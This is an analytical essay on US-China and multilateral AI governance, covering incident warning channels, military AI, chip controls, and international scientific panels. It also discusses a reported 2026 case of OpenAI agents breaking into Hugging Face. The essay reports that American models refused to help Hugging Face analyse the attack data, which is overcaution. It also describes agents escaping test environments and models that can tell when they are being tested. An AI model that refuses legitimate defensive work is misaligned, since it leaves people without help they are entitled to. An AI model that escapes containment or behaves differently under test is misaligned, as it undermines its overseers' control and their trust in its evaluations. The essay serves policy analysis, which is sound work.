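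Earlier warning agreements dealt with events that were easier to recognize. The United States and the Soviet Union deeply distrusted each other, but both knew what a nuclear detonation was, and in 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve one.

Suppose, by contrast, that a company in California is testing an AI agent's hacking skills. The agent gets out of its test environment, breaks into a server belonging to a shipping firm in Singapore and uses it to start several more agents. Engineers notice after six hours and shut down all the agents. Nobody is hurt, the firm loses no data, and no computer in China is affected.

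American officials applying their own proposal would ask whether the incident threatened national security. They could reasonably conclude that it was a security failure at one company, apologize to Singapore and send no alert to Beijing. Under the approach that Yuyuan Tantian describes, each country would tell the other at once whenever a model got out of control. If the same thing happened at a company in Hangzhou, Chinese officials following that approach would send an alert because the agent had escaped.

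If a newspaper revealed the Californian incident three weeks later, it would look to Beijing as if Washington had hidden an escape, while Washington would believe it had followed the rules. The channel was meant to prevent misunderstandings, but it would have caused one even though neither government broke a promise.

The Chinese criterion is sometimes the narrower of the two. If criminals downloaded an open-weight Chinese model and used it to attack American hospitals, Washington would probably see a threat to national security. Beijing could answer that the model had done what its users asked, so nobody had lost control of it, and that the attack was a matter for the police.

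This disagreement is partly about how dangerous AI is. People who fear losing control of AI want to hear about near misses, because a worse incident may follow. People who see AI as a tool are more likely to wait until there is damage, or at least a human adversary. The Chinese commentary is closer to the first view than the American proposal is, but it is linked to the state broadcaster and may not match what Chinese negotiators asked for in private.

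Both governments also have selfish reasons to report less than they want the other to report. An alert reveals to a rival what a company's model can do and where its security is weak, so officials will be tempted to set a high threshold for their own alerts and to complain when the other side does the same.

Even with an agreed threshold, a government cannot warn anyone about an incident it does not know about. American companies have no general federal duty to report AI incidents. California's frontier AI law requires developers to report most critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Unless the federal government requires faster reports, it might learn of the escape in the example from news reports.

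A direct line between two governments is of limited use if one of them refuses calls as a form of protest. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Chinese defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The crisis passed without further incident.

### Shenzhen and the November round

Trump and Xi met for the third time in 2026 on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Their hour-long meeting was notably friendly, as Ng (2026) described in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for super intelligence but "didn't get into the definition" of "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*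 (2026).

That same day Trump said he would not allow strong regulations to control the technology. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasted this with Xi's request for coordination on safety. The two statements could be compatible if the guardrails are few and apply only between the two countries, since Trump objected chiefly to global rules. But the guardrails have not been defined, so no one can tell what they would require.

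It is unclear whether the promised November round of the dialogue took place. Bessent had said there would be a dialogue in Shenzhen, but neither Xinhua's account of the leaders' meeting nor Reuters' report of an interview Bessent gave the next day mentions a session. On November 24, the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the round as planned for that month, in a caption to an article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri.

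Officials may have met without announcing it, or the Americans may have counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange. The exchange may instead have been postponed, which would not necessarily mean much, because the same teams were busy with tariffs. But this round was supposed to settle the questions about the channel, and neither government has published any answers.

Abiri's article proposed that the dialogue next consider what developers must do before they release a system. China already requires an assessment of public chatbots before release and the United States does not, so an agreement on this topic would require a larger change in current US policy than an incident channel does.

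### What Bessent said about military use

On November 20 Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also reached an agreement on weapons, and called it one of the main achievements of the trip. He said "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions". *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Reuters' report of the interview as carried by AsiaOne, also quoted him as saying that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement.

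Bessent's statements differ in scope. A rule for "any military decisions" would cover a drone choosing a target or a ship's defenses firing at an incoming missile, which may arrive too fast for a person to respond. A rule for launching "major" operations would allow both if a person had ordered the operation. The second rule is much easier for two modern armed forces to accept and is probably closer to what the leaders meant.

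The Chinese account contains no such agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This wording could include weapons but does not mention them, and Xinhua presents it as Xi's view of what both countries should do rather than as an agreement between them.

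| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, 2026: Bessent | Shenzhen, 2026: Xinhua |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people should control | the decision to use nuclear weapons | "any military decisions", or "major" operations | AI in general |
| Covers conventional weapons? | no | yes | not stated |
| Presented as | a joint position, in both accounts | an agreement between the leaders | a proposal by Xi |

Xi and Trump may well have discussed military AI and agreed in general terms, since neither would gain from defending autonomous weapons to the other. But without matching statements, China would be hard to hold to Bessent's version, especially since "human control" in Beijing can mean control by party bodies. The military memorandum the two governments promised in September would be a natural place to write down a shared rule.

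### Chips, copying and the American lead

Even if the two governments agreed about the dangers of AI, they would still be competing over it. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The rules have changed often, and in December 2025 Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. On November 16, 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. The new measures also cover data centers outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power. In his CNBC interview, Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a license, but that Chinese customers had ordered few because the country was trying to develop its own chips.

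Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named the new restrictions among the main tests of the improved relationship. The restrictions also make it harder to agree on AI safety. China's leaders have little reason to accept limits on their developers while the United States is already limiting them, and they can reasonably ask for chips in return for restraint. If Washington agreed, it would give up part of its lead for a promise it might not be able to verify.

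The American government also describes its lead as a safety measure. Bessent told CNBC that the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to stay ahead. He may be right that a country with better models can find and repair weaknesses in its software sooner. But if staying ahead is the safety policy, Chinese officials can hardly treat American safety proposals as separate from the competition. This supports their long-held suspicion that talk of AI safety is meant to preserve America's lead.

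Accusations that Chinese developers copy American models also affect the talks. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and training their own models on the answers. This practice, a form of distillation, saves the copier much of the cost of research, and the copy may lack the original's safeguards.

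Bessent's plan to share methods of testing AI would require some trust. A detailed test for whether a model can help with a cyberattack also shows what a dangerous answer looks like, so a government that believes the other side is stealing its companies' work will hesitate to share the test. Simple methods, such as how to check whether an agent can leave its test environment, would be safer to exchange.

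None of these disputes has stopped the leaders from meeting, and Bessent said that competition would not affect the understanding on military use. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. But tariffs will take some of their attention away from AI there, because the trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027, and Bessent is negotiating on both tariffs and AI.

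## Attempts to agree on the evidence: the safety report, the UN panel and joint testing

American and Chinese officials have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents but have not agreed on what counts as an incident. A shared scientific assessment is the obvious way to settle disputes like this, and if Haas was right about expert communities, it might also bring governments' interests closer. Governments have tried three versions since 2023: an international report on the risks of advanced AI, a scientific panel at the UN, and joint tests by national institutes.

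Most of this work concerns AI's dangers. Much less of it covers what a country gains by leading in AI, and a government like State C won't sign because of its beliefs about those gains.

### The International AI Safety Report

After the Bletchley Park summit, Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to produce the scientific report that participants had requested, according to the UK government. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, with contributions from 96 experts. Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, said in *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) that the UN climate panel's reports had inspired the safety report.

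The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), covers only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, where scientific understanding is weakest. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, which the first edition had covered. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated an expert to advise on the drafts. These experts gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the content. The report also states that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, so countries such as China and Kenya could nominate an adviser without accepting any of its findings.

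The report's contributors include people on opposite sides of the dispute over AI's significance. Kapoor was one of the writers, and Narayanan, Acemoglu and Hinton were senior advisers. Where experts disagree, the report gives the range of opinion and tries to explain it, rather than taking a vote or an average. For example, some experts consider a loss of control over AI implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction. The report attributes this disagreement to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. It also presents four OECD scenarios for the period to 2030, ranging from stagnation to a dramatic acceleration.

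This is an honest way to handle disagreement, but it lets each government pick the scenario it already believed in. Ministries can cite the same report whether they expect little from AI and plan for stagnation or expect a great deal and plan for acceleration.

The contributors agreed much more about the present. They found that AI capabilities were improving faster than many experts had expected, that the evidence for several risks had grown substantially, and that methods for managing them were improving but insufficient. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Models had also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a test might miss a dangerous ability.

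The United States had backed the 2025 edition but declined to back this one, although Bengio said American officials had commented on earlier drafts. The Commerce Department gave no explanation, so it is unclear whether the administration disliked the findings or was withdrawing from another international project.

Governments that did back the report drew different lessons from it. In one foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that safety is closely tied to inclusion for the Global South, and asked for fair access to computing power and data. In another, the British minister Kanishka Narayan hoped that a shared understanding would build trust and help people adopt AI. Later that month, most of the countries that had nominated advisers endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which left out severe risks even though the report had given them a common scientific text on the subject.

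### The vote on the UN panel

The UN's member states agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments would discuss the panel's findings. The General Assembly settled the details in a resolution in August 2025. The EU's representative welcomed the consensus on the resolution, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The panel's main task is to write an annual summary of existing research that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*. The panel covers only non-military AI.

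The consensus broke down over the appointments. The Secretary-General recommended 40 experts from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. They serve for three years in a personal capacity. In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list, and the Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The other 72 member states did not vote. The Inquirer reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, as did Russia and China.

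The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records the reasons governments gave. The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. She said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Paraguay also voted against and Tunisia abstained, but the record includes no reason for either decision. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing the expert's links to Russian institutions, including managing a state-owned bank.

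The American objection makes more sense as a worry about what the panel's work could lead to than as a complaint about the panel itself, whose 40 scientists may not recommend policies, let alone regulate anything. When the panel published its first report, Secretary-General António Guterres drew the policy conclusion that the scientists had avoided. He called for shared rules and told governments, "Do not wait" (United Nations (2026)). A government that opposes such rules could reasonably expect others to use the panel's work in the same way.

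Even the panel's supporters had disagreed about its independence. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in the negotiations, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that his group wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel and a larger one in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to keep technology companies from influencing the panel, but four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. The resolution also left the panel's working methods vague. At the February vote, Britain urged the panel's members to agree on how they would use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures.

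### What the panel and the Dialogue produced

The panel, co-chaired by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on July 1. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio says that science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Ressa calls the technology "transformative" but doubts that humanity will realize the promised gains on the current path.

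Some of the UN panel's findings concern how AI is distributed among countries. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports the panel's estimate that the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. The panel also argued that the divide between countries depends on their capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as on their access to it. These findings give developing countries a scientific text that addresses their main concern, which the International AI Safety Report covers only briefly.

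The panel could not settle how much AI matters. According to Mila, it judged the evidence on AI's macroeconomic effects too uneven for firm conclusions, and military uses are outside its scope. Economic growth and military power are the two main reasons for a government to see AI as worth competing for. The report gives a government little reason to change its mind, whether it expects AI to bring a decisive advantage in either area or doubts that AI will bring any.

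The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7 and was open to all 193 member states, along with companies, researchers and civil society. More than 1,500 written submissions arrived during the six months of consultations beforehand. Governments, which would negotiate the rules, were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

The United States took part despite its vote in February, but at working level. It sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline. Policy specialists met two weeks later, and Tanner and colleagues summarize that meeting without naming the speakers. Some participants called the Dialogue the first real opportunity for the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found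 the discussion abstract and could not see what would come next.

The same specialists saw some convergence on risk. They noted that the panel and the International AI Safety Report had both covered biosecurity, job disruption and effects on personal autonomy. They also said that the safety report's main categories (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) now appear in Chinese AI law. If so, the report has given rival governments some shared vocabulary, although the report acknowledges that the EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense.

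### The institutes and their joint tests

National testing institutes have tried to agree on the narrower question of how to measure what a model can do. The United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its other founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. China did not join, but *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025), a study for the China-based World Internet Conference, counts the network and its joint testing among the American contributions to AI governance.

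In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names that year. The new name also describes a smaller task. Joining a body devoted to safety implies that there is a danger to reduce, but a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated can still take part in measurement.

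For the first joint test, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes examined the largest version of Llama 3.1. They tested its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to invent facts not in a document it had been given. They found that small differences in method could change the results. A second exercise covered ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The models' safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English, and people had to check the automated graders. In 2025 the institutes went on to test AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. They were more interested in how to run such tests than in how the models scored.

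These results are modest but useful because a common testing method removes one source of disagreement. If two institutes get different scores because one allowed a model more attempts, their governments may argue about how dangerous the model is when the difference comes from the test. But institutes have to update the method as models change, and a model that can detect testing may still give them all the same misleading score.

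### Why a shared measurement does not settle the argument

Suppose institutes in two countries give the same AI agent 100 hacking tasks, and both find that it completes 60. They can agree on this number because they used the same tasks, tools and time limits, and anyone who doubts it can run the test again.

An agent's test score does not show how dangerous the agent is. Officials must first judge whether success in a test predicts success against a real bank or power grid with staff defending it. Then they must estimate how many attackers would use the agent, and whether it would help defenders more than attackers. Finally, they must decide how much risk to accept in return for its benefits. Evidence can inform the first two judgments, although it is often weak. The last is a choice about values, and governments with the same evidence may reasonably choose differently.

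A high score can also make an agreement harder to reach. An agent that is good at hacking is a threat to other countries' networks and an asset for its owner's intelligence service. In the earlier example, State C expected to gain 10 units of protection from a rule and lose 22 units by signing. Suppose that after the new test it puts the chance of severe harm at 8 percent instead of 5, and the value of leading in AI at 300 instead of 200. The rule now offers 0.08 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 16 units of protection, but the expected loss from signing rises to 2 + 0.10 × 300 = 32. The gap between loss and gain has grown from 12 units to 16, so State C is further from signing even though it accepts the evidence and takes the danger more seriously than before.

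The American government evidently wants to know what frontier models can do, but it is much less willing to let an international body interpret the evidence. It refused to back the safety report and opposed the UN panel, but it has continued to collect evidence for itself. In May 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. An executive order in June created a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government up to 30 days of access before a release, with a classified process for deciding which models it covers.

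### How far specialists agree

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), an international Delphi study, gives some idea of how far experts agree about AI's risks. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks in three anonymous rounds and could revise their answers after seeing one another's reasoning. They estimated how likely each risk was to cause harm at each of five levels of severity by late 2030, first under business as usual and then with pragmatic safeguards in place. The top level, catastrophic harm, meant losses such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial damage.

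Under business as usual, the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 10 percent or more for 18 of the 24 risks. It was 21.5 percent for AI with dangerous capabilities and 16.6 percent for competition between developers or states. With safeguards, the estimate stayed above 10 percent for five risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralization of power. It did not fall below 5 percent for any of the 24.

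A loss of $100 billion is about what one very destructive hurricane can cause, so an expert could expect a "catastrophe" in this sense without expecting anything close to a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one within five years would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 percent. The risks overlap, so the implied chance is lower, but it is still high enough to suggest that many respondents had the financial threshold in mind or set their probabilities too high.

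Averages also hide disagreement. The 95 percent confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9 to 26.4 percent, shows how precisely the study measured the panel's average, not how closely the experts agreed. Half of them could have answered 3 percent and the other half 40. People willing to rate 24 AI risks in three rounds are probably also more worried than other specialists. The study is good evidence that many experts take severe risks seriously, but weaker evidence of how large those risks are.

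Specialists agree more readily about what to study. In May 2026 Singapore hosted a meeting on priorities for AI safety research, which led to the 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, and officials from British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and the EU's AI Office. No contributor is listed as working for an American government agency.

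The contributors called for tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and for ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems. They also wanted better safeguards for open-weight models, which they estimated to be 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

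American and Chinese companies can agree on such a list because safety research is often, in the document's phrase, an "area of mutual interest". Sharing a better test for deceptive models helps everyone and reveals little that a competitor could use. The contributors did not have to agree on how likely a catastrophe is, since a 1 percent chance and a 20 percent chance both justify the research. They described their text as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document".

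They also noted that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with methods that already exist. For sexual abuse images made with AI, the science is fairly mature and the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards. Better evidence will not solve such problems, because nobody disputes the harm and the methods for reducing it are known.

The expert documents are not entirely independent of one another, because their contributors overlap. Bengio chaired the safety report, co-chairs the UN panel and sat on the steering committee in Singapore. Stephen Casper, Kwan Yee Ng, Ben Bucknall and Malcolm Murray contributed to the safety report, the Delphi study and the Singapore Consensus. Such overlap is normal in a young field and may help a community of experts to form, but a skeptical government can fairly say it has heard from the same people several times.

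### What the climate panel settled

Scholars proposed a scientific body for AI modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) well before the UN panel existed, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025). The UN's environmental and meteorological agencies founded the IPCC in 1988. Scientists write its reports, but governments help choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

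The procedure is slow and gives governments a chance to weaken the wording, but once they have approved a finding, they cannot easily dispute it in the next negotiation. The first report, in 1990, helped lead to the UN climate convention two years later. In 2021 the member governments approved a summary stating that human influence has unequivocally warmed the planet.

Agreement about the cause did not settle who should cut emissions, how quickly, or who should pay. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that spared developing countries from limits or would seriously harm the American economy. These conditions were about fairness and cost, so no finding about the atmosphere could have met them. Governments have argued over both ever since. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the IPCC.

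| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do governments approve the text? | yes, the summary line by line | no | no |
| Time between main reports | six to seven years | about one year | one year |
| Does it recommend policies? | no | no | no |
| US position in 2026 | announced its withdrawal | declined to back it | voted against the appointments |

The two AI bodies chose speed and independence over government approval. Their scientists can publish findings that governments dislike, but governments can ignore those findings without contradicting anything they have approved. Line-by-line approval would have given the United States and China a say over the wording and perhaps a reason to stand by it, but it would also have let either country delay a report for months.

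AI is in some ways a harder subject than the climate because there is no common unit for its danger. Climate negotiators can measure each country's contribution in tons of carbon dioxide and the result in degrees of warming. Nabil compared AI with nuclear weapons, arguing that rival powers broadly agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is harmful, while the lack of scientific consensus on long-term AI risks would make it hard for an international body even to set priorities. The reports of 2026 have weakened this argument where cyberattacks and biological weapons are concerned, because experts now agree that there is a serious problem, but it still applies to loss of control over AI.

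### Whether the panels can keep up

Critics can also object that AI changes too quickly for any panel to describe it, and the UN panel's own figures support this objection. The panel estimated that the length of software task an AI agent can handle doubles every four to seven months. That length would therefore grow by a factor of about three to eight between annual reports. Over the six years of an IPCC cycle, it would grow more than a thousandfold even at the slower rate.

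The International AI Safety Report shows how quickly a finding can become outdated. It used evidence published before December 2025 and concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control. By the following summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. In September, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, announced a brief on the incident. Bengio said that all three conditions researchers had warned about had been present in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it.

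Part of the contrast comes from a change of definition. The February report counted only situations in which people could not regain control, or could do so only at extreme cost. The September brief covers any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The Hugging Face attack meets the second definition but not the first, because people did stop it. The two bodies used the phrase differently within the same year, even though Bengio led one and co-chairs the other. American and Chinese officials trying to define it for an incident channel will probably struggle to agree as well.

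Defenders of the panels can answer that they now publish faster. Bengio's team published two interim updates between its first and second editions, and the UN panel released its brief within about two months of the incident. But the UN panel issued the brief as an advance, unedited version, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that such briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. Publishing faster therefore means losing some of the authority that makes a panel useful.

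A better reply is that capabilities have kept rising, so an old report is more likely to understate what AI can do than to exaggerate it, and a government can treat its findings as a minimum. Some findings also stay relevant longer than benchmark scores. The February warning that models can detect when someone is testing them is at least as important now that models have improved.

Even with faster publication, governments would still face the deeper problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Like the Collingridge dilemma, it is a choice between acting too early and acting too late, and the UN panel described much the same problem in July. Scientists can tell governments how strong the evidence is, but not how much to demand before acting. A government that sees AI as an ordinary technology will ask for more evidence than one that fears a catastrophe. The panel's next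 annual report will go to a second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, the last one the General Assembly has authorized so far.

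## What the cases have in common: beliefs or interests

If Nagar is right that beliefs about AI cause much of the difficulty, those beliefs should explain outcomes that interests do not. The two explanations usually predict the same outcome, because a government that profits from AI also tends to think well of it. The informative cases are those where governments with similar interests chose differently, or where a government accepted a disadvantage that its interests did not require.

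### The six cases side by side

The last column of the table gives the best explanation that mentions only commercial gain, the technological lead, sovereignty or distrust of a rival.

| Case | Assessments | Rule proposed | Outcome | Explanation from interest alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Britain: danger; US since 2025: prize; India and many others: tool for development | thresholds for severe risk | no thresholds, voluntary texts | few signatories had developers to regulate, and the US was protecting its own |
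| G20 | US: prize with ordinary risks; EU: product with some severe risks; China: driver of growth that needs UN rules | no new AI bodies, few new rules | 24 loose aims, no pledge on new bodies | the US wanted open markets, and the others kept their own laws |
| EU AI Act | European Parliament: the models themselves carry risks; France, Germany and Italy: the risks lie in how people use them | binding duties for the most capable models | duties in force, and enforceable since August 2026 | the duties fall mostly on American companies |
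| World AI Cooperation Organization | China: driver of growth, with some danger; other members: tool for development | cooperation on access, standards and risk | 38 founding members, no limits on developers | China gains customers and influence, members gain training, and rivals distrust China |
| US-China talks | both: prize and danger, in different proportions | warnings about incidents, human control of weapons | a channel with no agreed threshold, differing accounts on weapons | neither side wants to lose ground or reveal weaknesses |
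| Shared evidence | scientists: serious but uncertain risks; US: prize | a common scientific assessment | reports that most governments support and the US does not | the US avoids findings that others could use to demand rules |

Interests alone explain membership in the World AI Cooperation Organization well. India shares much of China's view of what AI is for, but distrust apparently kept it out. Other countries could join regardless of their beliefs about severe risks, because membership requires so little of them. Beliefs also do little to explain the American position on shared evidence, since the administration tests frontier models itself and objects mainly to international bodies interpreting the results.

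Beliefs explain more in the EU. Commercial interest can explain why the threshold spared European companies in 2023, but not why the rules for models above it concern loss of control and biological weapons. A government that only wanted to burden American rivals could have used simpler tools, such as digital taxes. At the G20, the American preference for open markets can be explained without beliefs, but the administration's reluctance to require safety tests cannot, because Amodei and Hassabis, who run two of the companies this reluctance would protect, had asked for such tests.

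Interests and beliefs both matter in the other two cases. The ministers in Seoul may have dropped their thresholds because few of their countries had developers to regulate. But the EU wanted binding rules and still left each company to propose its own level of acceptable risk, so disagreement about the level was probably an obstacle too. In the US-China talks, rivalry explains the absence of limits on developers, and beliefs help explain why the two sides might disagree about whether a harmless escape is worth reporting.

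Six cases are too few for firm conclusions, and the same American administration appears in most of them. A change of government offers a cleaner comparison, because a country's companies and rivals stay the same. Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirement for large training runs within days of taking office, when the American interest in leading had hardly changed, which points to beliefs. But the reversal was smaller than it looks, because Biden's order, in Chatham House's judgment, imposed "minimal binding constraints" and emphasized innovation and private investment. Britain's change of government points to interests instead. The new government had promised to regulate AI but, according to Chatham House, concentrated on attracting American investment.

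### The reactions to the July 2026 incident

OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face was a rough natural experiment, because officials in Washington, Beijing and Brussels could all read it in the same week. If these governments had disagreed because they lacked shared facts, their positions should have moved closer in the following months.

The White House at first said only that Kratsios had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). A week after the disclosure, Trump said the government was "looking at controls", according to Mitchell's *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls* (2026). But he did not want restrictions under which "all of a sudden we come in second to China", and he claimed China had "virtually no controls". In early August, officials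 showed selected companies the final version of a framework for overseeing frontier models. They did not let anyone photograph it, and it contained no process for public incident reporting, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

Members of Congress wanted to go further. A bill proposed within days of the disclosure would create a position in the Commerce Department to oversee AI security and have the department accredit outside auditors, according to a news report posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Lieu, a Democrat, also put forward a bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican.

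Chinese state media treated the incident as good publicity for Chinese models. Hugging Face had tried to use leading American models to analyze data from the attack, but they refused because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who concluded that openness and cooperation manage AI's risks better than technology barriers do. *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (China Economic Review, 2026) noted that Chinese state media increasingly present open models as an answer to an American "AI Iron Curtain".

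The Chinese foreign ministry did not become more receptive to warnings from American companies. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, partly because of the incident, the spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that spreading "threat narratives" could only hinder the global governance of AI, Xinhua reported.

The EU had a law to apply, the AI Act, and OpenAI notified it of the hack under that law, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October, Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel that the Commission had asked leading developers whether their models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organization based in the EU, Stanciuc reported. *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that Virkkunen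 called the existing rules perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents.

Each side therefore found support in the incident for the policy it already had. Trump concluded that America must stay ahead, the experts in the Global Times concluded that models should be open, and Virkkunen concluded that the EU had passed the right law. Most of the official steps that followed were under way before July. Trump had ordered the voluntary testing framework in June. Two years earlier, Parliament and the member governments had set the date when the Commission's enforcement powers would begin. The American and Chinese presidents had agreed in May to hold talks on AI, and Bessent already wanted a protocol to keep advanced models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings.

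The best evidence that the incident narrowed the gap is the channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September, since it covers incidents of roughly this kind. By then, concerns about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for their meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). But that article appeared only two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, so the incident can't be the only cause. The channel also commits each government to very little while its threshold is undefined.

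### Why the same facts can leave governments far apart

Even if every government learns from an incident in the same rational way, the differences between them can grow. Suppose states A and B from the earlier example both think that such an incident is five times as likely in a world where AI will cause severe harm as in one where it will not. Bayes' rule then tells each state to multiply its odds of severe harm by five:

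new odds = old odds × 5

State A, which sees AI as a danger, moves from 5 percent to about 21 percent. State B, which sees AI as an ordinary tool, moves from 0.1 percent to about 0.5 percent. The incident multiplies both states' odds by the same factor, but the gap between them grows from about 5 percentage points to about 20. State B also remains below the 1 percent at which it would sign the rule without compensation. It would reach 1 percent only if the incident were about ten times as likely in the dangerous world as in the other.

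State C, which fears AI as much as A does but also wants to win the race, would move to 21 percent too. That would be enough to make it sign if nothing else changed. But the incident, like a high score on a hacking test, might also raise the value C puts on leading. If that value doubled from 200 to 400, C would expect to lose as much from signing as it gained in protection, about 42 units each. Trump's answer in July, in which he spoke of both controls and staying ahead of China, fits this pattern.

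The incident cannot show whether beliefs or interests drove each power's reaction. All three learned the same facts, but those facts affected their interests differently. Controls would have slowed American companies, a Chinese company gained good publicity, and the EU had few frontier developers to protect. Their reactions are therefore what we would expect if they were acting on their interests. The incident is still evidence that shared information alone will not bring governments together.

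The debate over AI's importance tends to leave out beliefs about rivals' rules, such as the one behind Trump's remark about China. China checks public chatbots before their release, and the United States does not. A president who thinks China has no rules will overestimate how much American rules would set the United States back in the race. Correcting that mistake would not require any agreement about superintelligence.

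### Whether governments follow public opinion

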